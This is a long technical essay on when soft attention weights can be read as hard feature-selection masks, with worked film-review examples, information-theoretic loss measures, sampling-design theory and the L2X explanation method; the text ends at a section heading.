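# Soft attention weights and hard explanation masks: when one can be read as the other

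## Soft weights, hard masks and the different things their numbers mean

Attention is a component of many neural networks that sets how much each part of an input contributes to the next step of the computation. It assigns each part a positive weight, scales the weights so that they add up to one, and takes a weighted average. The parts, called features here, can be words in a sentence, patches of an image or entries in a patient's record. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), in *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, trace the use of attention in language research back to machine translation. They note that the weights also came to be used for interpretation, because they give a partial view into networks that are otherwise very hard to interpret. A researcher can display the weights as a heatmap over the input and read the darkest words as the reasons for a prediction.

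People who ask why a model made a decision usually want something simpler than a heatmap. A doctor asking why a program flagged a patient's notes wants to know which phrases it used and which it ignored. That answer is a hard mask, with a 1 for each phrase used and a 0 for each phrase ignored. Researchers therefore move between soft weights and hard masks, often by training a network with soft weights and then reporting the few features with the largest weights. Whether that list describes what the network did depends partly on what the weights meant, and a number between 0 and 1 can mean several things.

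### Pooling four words

Suppose a program has to judge whether a film review is favourable, and the review reads "slow start, superb ending". An earlier layer of the network has turned each word into a value. In practice the value is a long vector, but a single number is enough here: −2 for "slow", 0 for "start", 3 for "superb" and 1 for "ending". Another small calculation gives each word a score for relevance: 1.8, 0, 2.3 and 1.1, in the same order. The usual way to turn scores into weights is the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

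$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

Here $e_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its soft attention weight. The four exponentials are 6.05, 1, 9.97 and 3.00, and their total is 20.03, so the weights are 0.30, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.15. Attention pooling multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results: 0.30 × (−2) + 0.05 × 0 + 0.50 × 3 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.05. The rest of the network, the predictor, receives only this pooled value. If anything above zero counts as favourable, the verdict is favourable.

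Softmax divides every score by a parameter called the temperature before taking the exponential, and a higher temperature spreads the weight more evenly. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights in the example become 0.25, 0.01, 0.68 and 0.06; at 2, they become 0.29, 0.12, 0.38 and 0.21. A very high temperature brings all four close to 0.25, and a very low one puts nearly all the weight on "superb". Some designers let the network learn the temperature, and Galassi and colleagues describe a model that raises or lowers it as needed. Lowering the temperature does not by itself produce a two-word list, because "slow" loses weight as "superb" gains it. The two would share the weight equally as the temperature approached zero only if their scores were tied.

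The hard mask (1, 0, 1, 0) does produce a two-word list, keeping "slow" and "superb" and dropping the rest. Pooling with it takes the plain average of the kept values, (−2 + 3) / 2 = 0.5. The verdict is still favourable, but the pooled value has fallen by more than half. "Start" and "ending" no longer contribute, and "slow" now counts for as much as "superb". These are two separate losses, and each has its own measure.

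Comparing the mask with the soft weights directly would make little sense, because the mask adds up to 2 and the weights add up to 1. Dividing the mask by the number of features it keeps gives the normalised mask, (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), a probability distribution that is uniform over the selected features and zero elsewhere. The soft weights are also a probability distribution, so the same pooling formula works with either, and any distance between distributions can be used to compare them. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.2 in the example, so a fifth of the weight has to move to turn the soft weights into the normalised mask.

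A mask that keeps every word becomes uniform attention when normalised. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained text classifiers with attention weights frozen at uniform values and compared them with classifiers that learned their weights. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Learned weights scored 0.964 and uniform weights 0.960 on separating world news from business news, and 0.942 and 0.934 on separating hockey posts from baseball posts. The difference was larger for detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, where a few phrases in a long text carry the answer. Learned weights scored 0.775 on that task and uniform weights 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the first two tasks from their later tests because, they argued, weights a model can do without are no use as an explanation. The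 same reasoning applies to any shorter list of words derived from those weights.

### What 0.3 can mean

In the example, "slow" has a weight of 0.30, meaning that 30 per cent of the weight in the average falls on that word's value. The word does not account for 30 per cent of the prediction, since it contributes −0.6 to a total of 1.05 and so counts against the verdict. One word's weight can rise only if others fall. Softmax weights also depend only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 3 from every score leaves them unchanged, and a review made up entirely of irrelevant words would still receive weights that sum to one.

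An inclusion probability, by contrast, is the probability that a randomly drawn mask includes a given word. For example, a procedure might always keep two words, choosing "slow" and "superb" with probability 0.6, "superb" and "ending" with probability 0.3, and "start" and "superb" with probability 0.1. The inclusion probabilities are then 0.6 for "slow", 0.1 for "start", 1 for "superb" and 0.3 for "ending", and they sum to 2. Inclusion probabilities always sum to the expected mask size, because the size of a mask is the sum of its zeros and ones, and the average of each entry is its inclusion probability. This holds even when the choices depend on one another, as they do here.

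Shares and inclusion probabilities coincide when every mask holds exactly one feature. Researchers have read softmax weights this way for years in hard attention, where a model draws one item with probability equal to its weight and passes on only that item's value. *Attention* (Singh and Buckley, 2023) builds a general account on the same idea and treats ordinary soft attention as the average over all possible draws. On that reading, 0.30 is the probability of drawing "slow", and 1.05 is the average value that many draws would return.

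For larger masks, inclusion probabilities must be converted before they can be compared with attention weights. If every mask keeps exactly *k* features, dividing the inclusion probabilities by *k* gives the average of the normalised masks. For the two-word procedure above, this gives 0.30, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.15, which is the attention vector from the film review. With two-word masks, an attention weight of 0.3 therefore corresponds to an inclusion probability of 0.6.

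When every mask keeps *k* words, no share can exceed 1/*k*, because no inclusion probability can exceed 1. The weight of 0.68 that "superb" receives at the lower temperature could not come from averaging two-word masks, because it would require an inclusion probability of 1.36. Dividing by the expected size can also give the wrong share when masks vary in size. If a procedure keeps "superb" alone half the time and "superb", "slow" and "ending" the other half, the expected size is 2 and the division gives "superb" a share of 0.5. The true average of the normalised masks is 0.67, because "superb" gets all the weight when it is the only word kept.

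The last kind of number is an independent gate, which scales a feature without reference to the others. Gates usually come from applying the sigmoid function, $1/(1+\exp(-e_i))$, to each score separately. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known case, the squeeze-and-excitation block. The block averages each channel of an image network over the whole image, passes the averages through two small layers and a sigmoid, and multiplies each channel by its resulting gate. A channel with a gate of 0.3 passes at 30 per cent of its strength, and every other channel can still pass at full strength. The gates therefore have no fixed sum. For the film review's scores, they add up to 3.02. Subtracting 3 from every score lowers the sum to 0.74 but leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

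| Kind of number | slow | start | superb | ending | Sum | A value of 0.3 means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an average (softmax) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1 | 30 per cent of the pooling weight falls on this feature |
| Inclusion probability (two-word masks) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2, the expected mask size | the feature belongs to 30 per cent of the masks drawn |
| Independent gate (sigmoid) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | not fixed; here 3.02 | the feature passes at 30 per cent of its strength |

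Part of the confusion arises because a sigmoid output can be used as a probability or as a multiplier. Galassi and colleagues suggest reading a sigmoid weight as the probability that an element is relevant, and a softmax weight as the probability that it is the most relevant one. If a program then samples a 0 or 1 independently for each feature, using its sigmoid output as the probability of a 1, the outputs are inclusion probabilities and their sum is the expected size of the mask. If the program instead multiplies each feature by its sigmoid output, nothing is random and every feature with a positive output stays in the computation.

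This difference matters when choosing a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense for inclusion probabilities because it keeps the features that are in the mask more often than not. The same threshold can keep at most two features when applied to shares. The film reviews in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments average 179 tokens, so the average share is below 0.006, and a threshold of 0.5 would usually keep no tokens.

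### Support, maximal set and the lists in between

Turning soft weights into a hard mask is called discretisation, and it requires a rule for choosing features. One rule selects the support, the set of all features whose weight is not zero. With softmax this rule selects every feature, because an exponential is never zero, so "start" is included with a weight of 0.05 along with "superb". Rounding on a computer can still produce a zero. At the other extreme, a rule can select the maximal set, which contains the features tied for the largest weight. In the example that is "superb" alone. Ties are rare with real-valued scores, so the maximal set of a softmax vector nearly always has one member.

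Useful explanations tend to be larger than the maximal set and smaller than the support. Keeping the two heaviest words gives "slow" and "superb", and keeping every word with a weight above 0.1 adds "ending". The same attention vector has now produced masks of one, two, three and four words, and it gives no reason to prefer any of them. The ambiguity disappears only when all the non-zero weights are equal, because the support and the maximal set are then the same set and the attention vector is already a normalised mask.

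Nearly equal weights cause a different problem. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, grouped the internal representations of words by attention rank and estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output. When the weights were nearly equal, their order did not match the order of the information. A rule that keeps the top five of twenty almost equal weights may therefore be selecting words based on noise. Wen and colleagues also found that widening the differences between weights improved the match in most cases. This supports using peaked weights, though they are further from a uniform choice among several features.

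*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) also provides direct evidence about lists cut from the top of the ranking. Serrano and Smith took trained text classifiers, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and repeated this down the ranking until the predicted class changed. In the film review, removing "superb" is enough to change the class, because the weights become 0.6 for "slow", 0.1 for "start" and 0.3 for "ending", and the pooled value drops to −0.9. In real classifiers that attend over hundreds of words, the predicted class often stayed the same until the removals had gone far into the tiny weights. A short list of the heaviest words would have left out much of what supported those predictions.

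### Training through a hard choice

If people want a list, a network could use a hard mask from the start, but training it is difficult. Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it would alter the error. A small change in a score usually leaves a hard mask unchanged, and at the threshold the mask jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. Galassi and colleagues note that hard attention takes less computation to run for this kind of selection but needs more elaborate training, such as reinforcement learning.

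The straight-through estimator is a common way to train the scores behind a hard mask. On the forward pass, the network computes its prediction with the hard mask. On the backward pass, the training program computes the gradient as though the network had used the soft weights. This gives the scores a usable signal, though the gradient belongs to a calculation the network did not perform. Gumbel-softmax sampling, which adds random noise to the scores and applies a softmax, is another way to train them.

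### The dispute over attention as explanation

An explanation's plausibility is easy to confuse with its faithfulness. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls an attention pattern plausible if it makes sense to an expert, and faithful if it represents how the model reached its output. A heatmap that highlights "superb" is plausible whether or not the network relied on that word, and only an intervention, such as removing the word, can show that it did.

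In 2019, researchers publicly disagreed about whether ordinary attention weights are faithful. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights in recurrent networks, which read a text in sequence, agreed only weakly with two other measures of importance, the gradient and the change in output after deleting a word. They also searched for substitute weights as different as possible from the originals, and in many cases found some that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. Serrano and Smith independently reached a similar conclusion. In their hierarchical models, removing the sentence with the highest weight left the decision unchanged in over 84 per cent of test documents. In most of their models with an encoder, removing items in order of gradient changed the decision with fewer removals than going in order of attention for over half the documents.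 Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and had chosen substitutes separately for each text. They instead trained a complete second network to give the same predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but for the same change in output, the weights could not differ as much from the originals as Jain and Wallace's substitutes had. The second network's weights also worked poorly in a simpler model that sees each word in isolation, which scored 0.700 with them on film reviews and 0.905 with the original weights, though on one medical task they did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an explanation, though not the only one, and conceded that anyone seeking a single faithful explanation should hesitate to rely on it.

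In the film review, putting 0.975 of the weight on "ending" and 0.025 on "superb" gives a pooled value of 1.05, the same as before. The output places only one condition on the four weights, so other sets of weights can produce it too, and a review of 179 words leaves far more freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that this freedom alone proves little about a trained model, which computes one particular set of weights. But it means we can't infer from the output that the network must have used the words in the heatmap.

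Later papers have mostly narrowed the question. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that a developer who wants to know which words mattered most should use saliency methods, which measure the influence of the input on the output, and has no compelling reason to use attention. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) survey the debate in *Is Attention Explanation?*, and *There is More to Attention* (2025) credits them with the view that attention may serve as a partial explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still presents the debate as unresolved in the same terms, saying that different attention patterns can produce the same output and that each pattern is one hypothesis among several.

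In most of these networks, an encoder mixes each word with its neighbours before attention is applied, so the weight labelled "superb" applies to a representation that may also contain information about "slow". Jain and Wallace measured the effect by comparing how attention and gradients rank the words, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was about 0.4 with a recurrent encoder and 0.69 with a simple one that handles each word separately. On a question-answering task that requires two supporting facts, the figures were 0.17 and 0.84 respectively. Serrano and Smith found a similar pattern: without an encoder, decisions flipped after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did. A mask over mixed representations can therefore record exactly what the attention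 layer passed on and still be a poor list of the words the network used.

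## What is lost when weights become a mask, and when masks become weights

Even if each representation held information about only one word, soft weights and a mask would produce different averages. In the film review, replacing the weights with the mask for "slow" and "superb" lowered the pooled value from 1.05 to 0.5. The replacement has two steps. Truncation sets the weight of every unselected feature to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one. Flattening then makes the remaining weights equal. The loss from each step can be calculated exactly from the weights alone. The numbers used below to illustrate these losses are invented.

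### Truncation and flattening

The cost of each step is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $r$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as $p$ puts more weight where $r$ has little. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits.

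Let $q$ be the soft weights, $S$ the set of kept features, $k$ the number of features in it and $m$ the total weight on them. Truncation divides each kept weight by $m$, which gives a new distribution $q^S$. Every kept weight grows by the same factor, $1/m$, so the logarithm in the formula has the same value for every kept feature. Its average is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^S\,\|\,q)=-\log_2 m$$

*A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) derives this identity for masks that keep the $k$ largest weights. The paper aims to speed up language models by having them attend to fewer words. It also shows that the total variation distance between the original and truncated weights is exactly $1-m$, the weight dropped. The same algebra works for any kept set, and keeping the largest weights maximizes $m$ for a given $k$. Reversing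 the order of the two distributions makes the divergence infinite whenever truncation drops a feature with nonzero weight.

Flattening replaces $q^S$ with the normalised mask $u^S$, which gives each kept feature a weight of $1/k$. The cost is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^S\,\|\,u^S)=\log_2 k-H(q^S),\qquad H(q^S)=-\sum_{i\in S}q^S_i\log_2 q^S_i$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its weight. It reaches its maximum of $\log_2 k$ when all $k$ weights are equal, so flattening them loses nothing. The loss approaches $\log_2 k$ when one kept feature holds nearly all the weight. Someone who only wants a faster model can stop after truncation and leave the kept weights unequal, but a yes-or-no list also requires flattening.

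With weights $q$ = (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125), keeping the first two features retains 0.75 of the weight, so truncation loses $-\log_2 0.75$ = 0.415 bits. The kept weights become 2/3 and 1/3, with an entropy of 0.918 bits, so flattening them loses another 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits. Keeping all four features loses nothing to truncation. The entropy of $q$ is 1.75 bits, so flattening loses 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 bits. The mask that keeps all four features therefore loses less in total, 0.25 bits against 0.497, even though it would be useless as an explanation because it rules out no feature.

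For the film review's weights of 0.30, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.15, the total is lowest for a list of intermediate length:

| Words kept | Truncation loss (bits) | Flattening loss (bits) | Sum | Total variation distance from the soft weights | Pooled value (soft weights: 1.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| slow, superb | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| slow, superb, ending | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
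| all four | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

As the list grows, truncation loss falls and flattening loss usually rises. The best mask has three words when loss is measured by the divergence, in bits, and two when it is measured by total variation distance. The measures disagree because the divergence depends on ratios between weights, while total variation distance depends on differences. Anyone who sets an explanation's length by minimising loss therefore also has to choose a measure.

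Adding the two losses is a convention. Both divergences take the truncated weights as their first argument, so their sum is not a divergence between the original weights and the mask. Measuring the flattening step from the mask instead, as $\mathrm{KL}(u^S\,\|\,q^S)$, gives 0.085 bits in the two-feature example above. Adding the truncation loss then gives exactly $\mathrm{KL}(u^S\,\|\,q)$, which is 0.5 bits. The two ways of measuring flattening give similar values in that example, but they differ more when a mask includes a feature with very little weight. For truncated weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the flattening loss is 0.92 bits measured from the truncated weights and 2.33 bits measured from the mask.

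### How much weight a short list can hold

Softmax gives every feature a nonzero weight. Martins and Astudillo (2016) point out in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* that people who want a sparse distribution commonly set weights below a threshold to zero. How much weight this removes depends on how far apart the scores are.

Tzachristas and colleagues give a guarantee based on the gap $\Delta$ between the lowest kept score and the highest dropped one. With $n$ features in total, the dropped weight satisfies

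$$1-m\le\frac{1}{1+\frac{k}{n-k}e^{\Delta}}$$

To keep 32 of 10,000 features and guarantee that no more than 0.01 per cent of the weight is dropped, the gap between the lowest kept score and the highest dropped score must be about 15. The lowest kept feature would then have over three million times the weight of the highest dropped one. The gap must be this large because the bound allows for the worst case, in which all the dropped features have the same score.

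They also work out what to expect when the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For large $n$, the fraction of features needed to keep the dropped weight at $\varepsilon$ is approximately

$$\frac{k}{n}\approx 1-\Phi\left(\sigma+\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If 10 per cent of the weight may go, the formula gives 61 per cent of the features for $\sigma=1$, 24 per cent for $\sigma=2$ and 4 per cent for $\sigma=3$. At $\sigma=1$, the ten heaviest words of a 179-word review would hold only about 28 per cent of the weight, for a truncation loss of about 1.8 bits. These percentages are only a rough guide to real networks. In the language model BERT, Tzachristas and colleagues found scores with heavier tails than a normal distribution. Some of its attention components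 were so sharply peaked that a very small number of words held nearly all the weight.

### What reaches the predictor

Neither loss in bits accounts for the values that the weights multiply. The predictor receives only the pooled vector, so a large loss may not affect its output and a small one may change it a great deal.

The total variation distance does limit how far the pooled vector can move. Suppose that no feature's value vector $v_i$ is longer than $C$. Changing a feature's weight by some amount then moves the pooled vector by at most that amount times $C$. The sizes of all the changes add up to twice the total variation distance, so for any two sets of weights $p$ and $r$,

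$$\left\|\sum_i p_i v_i-\sum_i r_i v_i\right\|\le 2C\,\mathrm{TV}(p,r)$$

Tzachristas and colleagues state this bound for truncation, but the argument also holds for flattening and for both steps together. In the four-feature example $q$, the mask that keeps two features and the mask that keeps all four are both at a distance of 0.25 from the soft weights. If the value vectors have length at most 1, either mask can move the pooled vector by at most 0.5, even though one mask loses twice as many bits as the other.

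In the film review, the bound for the two-word mask is 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2, and the actual change is 0.55. Almost all of that change comes from flattening, even though flattening loses only 0.05 bits. Truncation, which drops "start" and "ending" and rescales the rest, gives weights of 0.375 for "slow" and 0.625 for "superb" and raises the pooled value slightly, from 1.05 to 1.125. Flattening then lowers it to 0.5 by shifting an eighth of the weight from "superb", which has a value of 3, to "slow", which has a value of −2.

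Truncation has little effect here because the dropped words are, on average, similar to the kept ones. Tzachristas and colleagues prove an exact identity for this. If $\mu_{\text{kept}}$ and $\mu_{\text{dropped}}$ are the weighted averages of the kept and dropped values, then

$$\sum_i q_i v_i-\sum_i q^S_i v_i=(1-m)\left(\mu_{\text{dropped}}-\mu_{\text{kept}}\right)$$

In the example, the dropped words average 0.75 and the kept words 1.125. Multiplying the difference of −0.375 by the dropped weight of 0.2 gives the change from truncation, −0.075. The same paper offers two bounds that need less information than the identity. One multiplies the dropped weight by the largest distance between a kept value and a dropped value, which gives 0.6 in the film review. The other uses the spread of the values around their weighted average and gives 1.09. Both are far above the true change of 0.075 because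 neither accounts for the partial cancellation between positive and negative values.

If every feature has the same value, any set of weights gives the same pooled vector. A review might contain "superb", "excellent", "wonderful" and "brilliant", each with a value of 3 and a weight of 0.25. Keeping only "superb" drops three quarters of the weight and loses 2 bits, but the pooled value is still 3, so the prediction cannot change. Long texts often repeat the same evidence in different words, which could help explain why uniform weights did nearly as well as learned ones in some of Wiegreffe and Pinter's text classifiers.

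An unchanged prediction is therefore weak evidence that a mask is complete. In the example with four words of praise, the mask for "superb" preserves the output exactly, but the network gave each of the three omitted words the same weight. A mask for "excellent" alone would also preserve the output. Dropped features can also differ greatly from one another and still have the same average as the kept ones. Two dropped words with equal weights and values of 10 and −4 have an average of 3, so removing both from a review whose kept words average 3 would not change the pooled value.

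Conversely, a feature with a tiny weight can matter if its value vector is very long, which is why $C$ appears in the bound. Whether a change in the pooled value affects the prediction depends on the predictor. A yes-or-no verdict can stay the same after a large change, as it does when the film review's pooled value falls by half, and it can flip after a small change near the threshold.

### Weights as an average of masks

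A soft weight vector can also represent many masks at once. A random feature selector may keep one pair of words on one run and another pair on the next, and a researcher may want to describe these selections with a single set of weights. Survey statisticians have long studied the same problem with samples of people or businesses.

Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, define a sampling design as a probability distribution over all subsets of a population. For subsets of a fixed size $k$, the average normalised mask equals the inclusion probabilities divided by $k$. Because pooling is a weighted sum, pooling with these average weights gives the average of the pooled vectors from the individual masks. This extends Singh and Buckley's reading of soft attention from draws of a single item to masks of any fixed size.

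An average of normalised masks of size $k$ has no weight above $1/k$. Conversely, every weight vector with no entry above $1/k$ is an average of such masks. Warmuth and Kuzmin (2008), in *Randomized Online PCA Algorithms with Regret Bounds*, prove this with a procedure that finds the masks. Their algorithm has to choose a group of forecasters repeatedly and learn from the results. Storing a probability for every possible group would take too much memory, so the algorithm stores one capped weight per forecaster and recovers a random group from the weights when it needs one.

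The procedure removes masks from the weight vector one at a time. At each step, it picks $k$ features with weight left, including every feature that is at the cap. It subtracts as much of that mask as it can without making a weight negative or leaving an unpicked feature above the cap. The cap shrinks in proportion to the total weight remaining. The procedure ends after at most $n$ masks. For $q$ = (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) and two-feature masks, it returns {1,2} with probability 0.5, {1,3} with probability 0.25 and {1,4} with probability 0.25. Feature 1 is exactly at the cap of 0.5, so every mask must include it, and no other mixture of pairs gives these weights. With three-feature masks, the cap is 1/3, which feature 1 exceeds, so no mixture exists.

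The possible averages form a solid whose corners are the masks. This solid, called a hypersimplex, contains every vector with entries between 0 and 1 that sum to $k$. For two features out of four, it is an octahedron with six corners, one for each pair. Dividing by $k$ turns the hypersimplex into the set of weight vectors with no entry above $1/k$. When $k=1$, this cap is 1 and the set includes every weight vector. As $k$ increases, the cap falls and the set shrinks, until only uniform weights remain at $k=n$.

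Training methods that approximate masks can produce vectors outside the hypersimplex, the set of vectors whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and sum to $k$. In *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, Xie and Ermon (2019) train networks with relaxed masks that are meant to lie in this set. They build each mask by applying softmax $k$ times, reducing the scores of features that have already received weight, and adding up the results. For a mask that keeps both of two features, the exact answer is (1, 1), but at a temperature of 0.4 the method gives (1.05, 0.95), and 1.05 is too large to be an inclusion probability.

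Survey statisticians meet the same limit when they sample businesses in proportion to size, because the formula can give a very large business an inclusion probability above 1. *Exponential inequalities for sampling designs* (2020) describes the standard repair, which sets such probabilities to 1 and recalculates the others until none exceeds 1. At the lower temperature in the film review, the weights are 0.25, 0.01, 0.68 and 0.06, and "superb" exceeds the cap of 0.5 for two-word masks. The standard repair lowers it to 0.5 and shares the excess among the other words in proportion to their weights, giving 0.39, 0.02, 0.50 and 0.09. Wang and Lu (2015), in *Projection onto the capped simplex*, instead compute the nearest permitted vector in Euclidean distance. Their method adds the same amount to each of the other three words, giving 0.31, 0.07, 0.50 and 0.12. Both repairs move 0.18 of the weight,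 the least that any repair could move. The proportional repair multiplies each of the other three weights by about 1.6, so "start" remains very small, whereas Wang and Lu's method raises it to several times its original weight.

### Sampling from the weights does not always return them

A selector can satisfy the cap and still have average masks that differ from its weights. Xie and Ermon draw features one at a time without replacement, with probability proportional to the weights of the features that remain. They test the method by drawing two features with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Across all six possible pairs, the inclusion probabilities are 0.235, 0.441, 0.608 and 0.716. Halving these gives average weights of 0.117, 0.221, 0.304 and 0.358, which are more even than the original weights. The heaviest feature's average falls below its weight because it can appear only once in each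 mask.

To get the original weights back, a selector would need inclusion probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 while always keeping two features. Tillé and Wilhelm call this problem "far from being simple" and report that statisticians have proposed several dozen methods for it. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) uses one of them, conditional Poisson sampling, to choose which items in a dataset to label. This method draws a Poisson sample, using a separate weighted coin to decide whether to include each item, and repeats the draw until the sample is the right size.

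Discarding samples changes the inclusion probabilities, so the coin probabilities need adjusting first. In the two-word procedure from the film review, the inclusion probabilities were 0.6 for "slow", 0.1 for "start", 1 for "superb" and 0.3 for "ending". Flipping coins with these probabilities and keeping only two-word masks would raise the probability for "slow" to 0.74 and lower those for "start" and "ending" to 0.05 and 0.21. Skalnes and Oberst use an existing algorithm to find coin probabilities that produce the intended inclusion probabilities after the discards.

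Without the discards, mask size varies. The same four coins produce a two-word mask 51 per cent of the time, "superb" alone 25 per cent of the time, and three or four words in the remaining cases. The average share of "superb" is then 0.59, compared with 0.5 in the fixed-size procedure, even though all four inclusion probabilities are the same. When mask size varies, a researcher who wants to calculate the average weights from the inclusion probabilities also needs to know how each feature's presence relates to the size of the mask. Masks from human annotators have this problem too, because annotators rarely highlight the same number of words.

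The cap also disappears when mask sizes vary. *Fast compression of MCMC output* (2021), which selects small subsets from long runs of random simulation, represents every possible subset as a corner of a cube with one dimension per item. Inclusion probabilities are then an average of the corners, and they need not add up to a whole number. One corner is the empty mask, which cannot be normalised because that would mean dividing by zero.

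### Which features occur together

Even with a fixed mask size, inclusion probabilities show only how often each feature appears, not which features appear together. Suppose a selector keeps two of four features, and each has an inclusion probability of 1/2. It might choose {1,2} half the time and {3,4} the other half, or it might choose each of the six possible pairs with probability 1/6. In both cases, every feature has an average weight of 0.25.

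The missing information is the joint inclusion probability, the chance that two particular features are in the same mask. For features 1 and 2, it is 1/2 under the selector with two pairs and 1/6 under the selector with six. It can also be zero. *Determinantal Sampling Designs* (2015) gives a construction that picks exactly one item from each of several groups when the inclusion probabilities are equal and the population divides evenly. With {1,2} and {3,4} as the groups, features 1 and 2 never appear together, but each feature still has an inclusion probability of 1/2.

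These selectors can behave very differently. Suppose features 1 and 2 have a value of 4, and features 3 and 4 have a value of −4. Soft weights of 0.25 give a pooled value of 0. The selector that chooses {1,2} or {3,4} gives 4 or −4, while the selector that takes one feature from each group always gives 0. A linear predictor has the same average output in all three cases, but a nonlinear one may not.

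The amount of missing information grows quickly with the number of features. Xie and Ermon note that specifying an arbitrary distribution over masks of size $k$ takes $\binom{n}{k}-1$ numbers, and that their own family of distributions uses only $n-1$. The counts are 5 and 3 for two features out of four, and 15,503 and 19 for five words out of twenty.

Statisticians treat the choice among designs with the same inclusion probabilities as a separate decision. *In Search of the Most Balanced Sampling Design* (2026) assigns a cost to each possible sample and looks for the design that matches the prescribed probabilities at the lowest average cost. Tillé and Wilhelm explain that conditional Poisson sampling instead has the highest entropy of any fixed-size design with the given inclusion probabilities, so it is as random as those constraints permit. In the four-feature example, it draws all six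 pairs with equal probability. This is a reasonable default for someone who has only the weights, but it would poorly describe a selector that has learned to choose words in phrases.

### A top-k mask that no one drew

The loss of joint information becomes a practical problem when someone turns average weights back into a mask. For example, suppose a selector always keeps two words from the review "not funny or clever, too long and loud". It chooses "not funny" and "not clever" with probability 0.26 each, and "too long" and "too loud" with probability 0.24 each. Every mask it draws is a readable reason.

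The inclusion probabilities are 0.52 for "not", 0.48 for "too", 0.26 each for "funny" and "clever", and 0.24 each for "long" and "loud". A top-two rule therefore returns "not" and "too", a pair that the selector never draws. Neither word explains much without the adjective drawn with it. Dividing the inclusion probabilities by two does not change the top two, because it preserves the ranking.

The problem doesn't show up in the loss measures either. "Not" and "too" together hold half the average weight, more than any other pair, so their truncation loss of 1 bit is the lowest possible for two words. Their shares are almost equal, so flattening them loses only about 0.001 bits. The pair "not" and "funny", which the selector does draw, holds only 0.39 of the weight and has a truncation loss of 1.36 bits. The top-two mask is therefore the best two-word summary of the average weights, but it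 isn't a mask the selector draws.

Warmuth and Kuzmin's procedure can't recover the original masks from these weights. If it begins with the two heaviest words, it assigns the pair "not" and "too" a probability of 0.48, and the remaining weight still satisfies the cap. The resulting mixture has the same average as the original selector, but the original selector never chooses that pair. A researcher who wants to report a mask that the selector would choose therefore has to record the masks as the selector draws them.

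## Learning to Explain: training on sampled weights, explaining with the top k features

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, an early method that trains on randomly drawn soft masks and then reports a list of the top $k$ features. The user chooses $k$. L2X explains an existing model, such as a classifier of film reviews, and needs only that model's outputs.

L2X trains two networks together. The selector takes in the whole input and gives every feature a score. The predictor receives the input with most features blanked out and is trained to reproduce the original model's output. After training, explaining a new input takes a single pass through the selector. When Chen and colleagues timed the explanation of 10,000 examples, L2X was much faster, even with its training time included, than LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that query the original model thousands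 of times per example.

### Choosing features by mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. L2X looks for the $k$ features of each input that have the most mutual information with the model's output. Calculating it directly would require the probability of each output given only the selected features, which is impossible to compute for most models. The predictor supplies an estimate, $Q$, which gives a lower bound:

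$$I(X_S;Y)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(Y\mid X_S)\right]+H(Y)$$

Here $X_S$ is the selected features, $Y$ is the original model's output and $H(Y)$ is the entropy of that output. The entropy does not depend on the selection, so training only has to raise the first term on the right, the average log-probability that the predictor assigns to the original model's answer. The inequality is called a variational bound, and its two sides are equal only when the predictor's estimate is exact. A single network has to make this estimate for every possible selection, and there are more than $10^{19}$ ways to select ten words out of 400.

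*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the mutual information interpretation depends on the predictor matching the true probabilities. Training a predictor alongside one selector does little to make it match those probabilities for selections that the selector never makes.

### Drawing a soft mask

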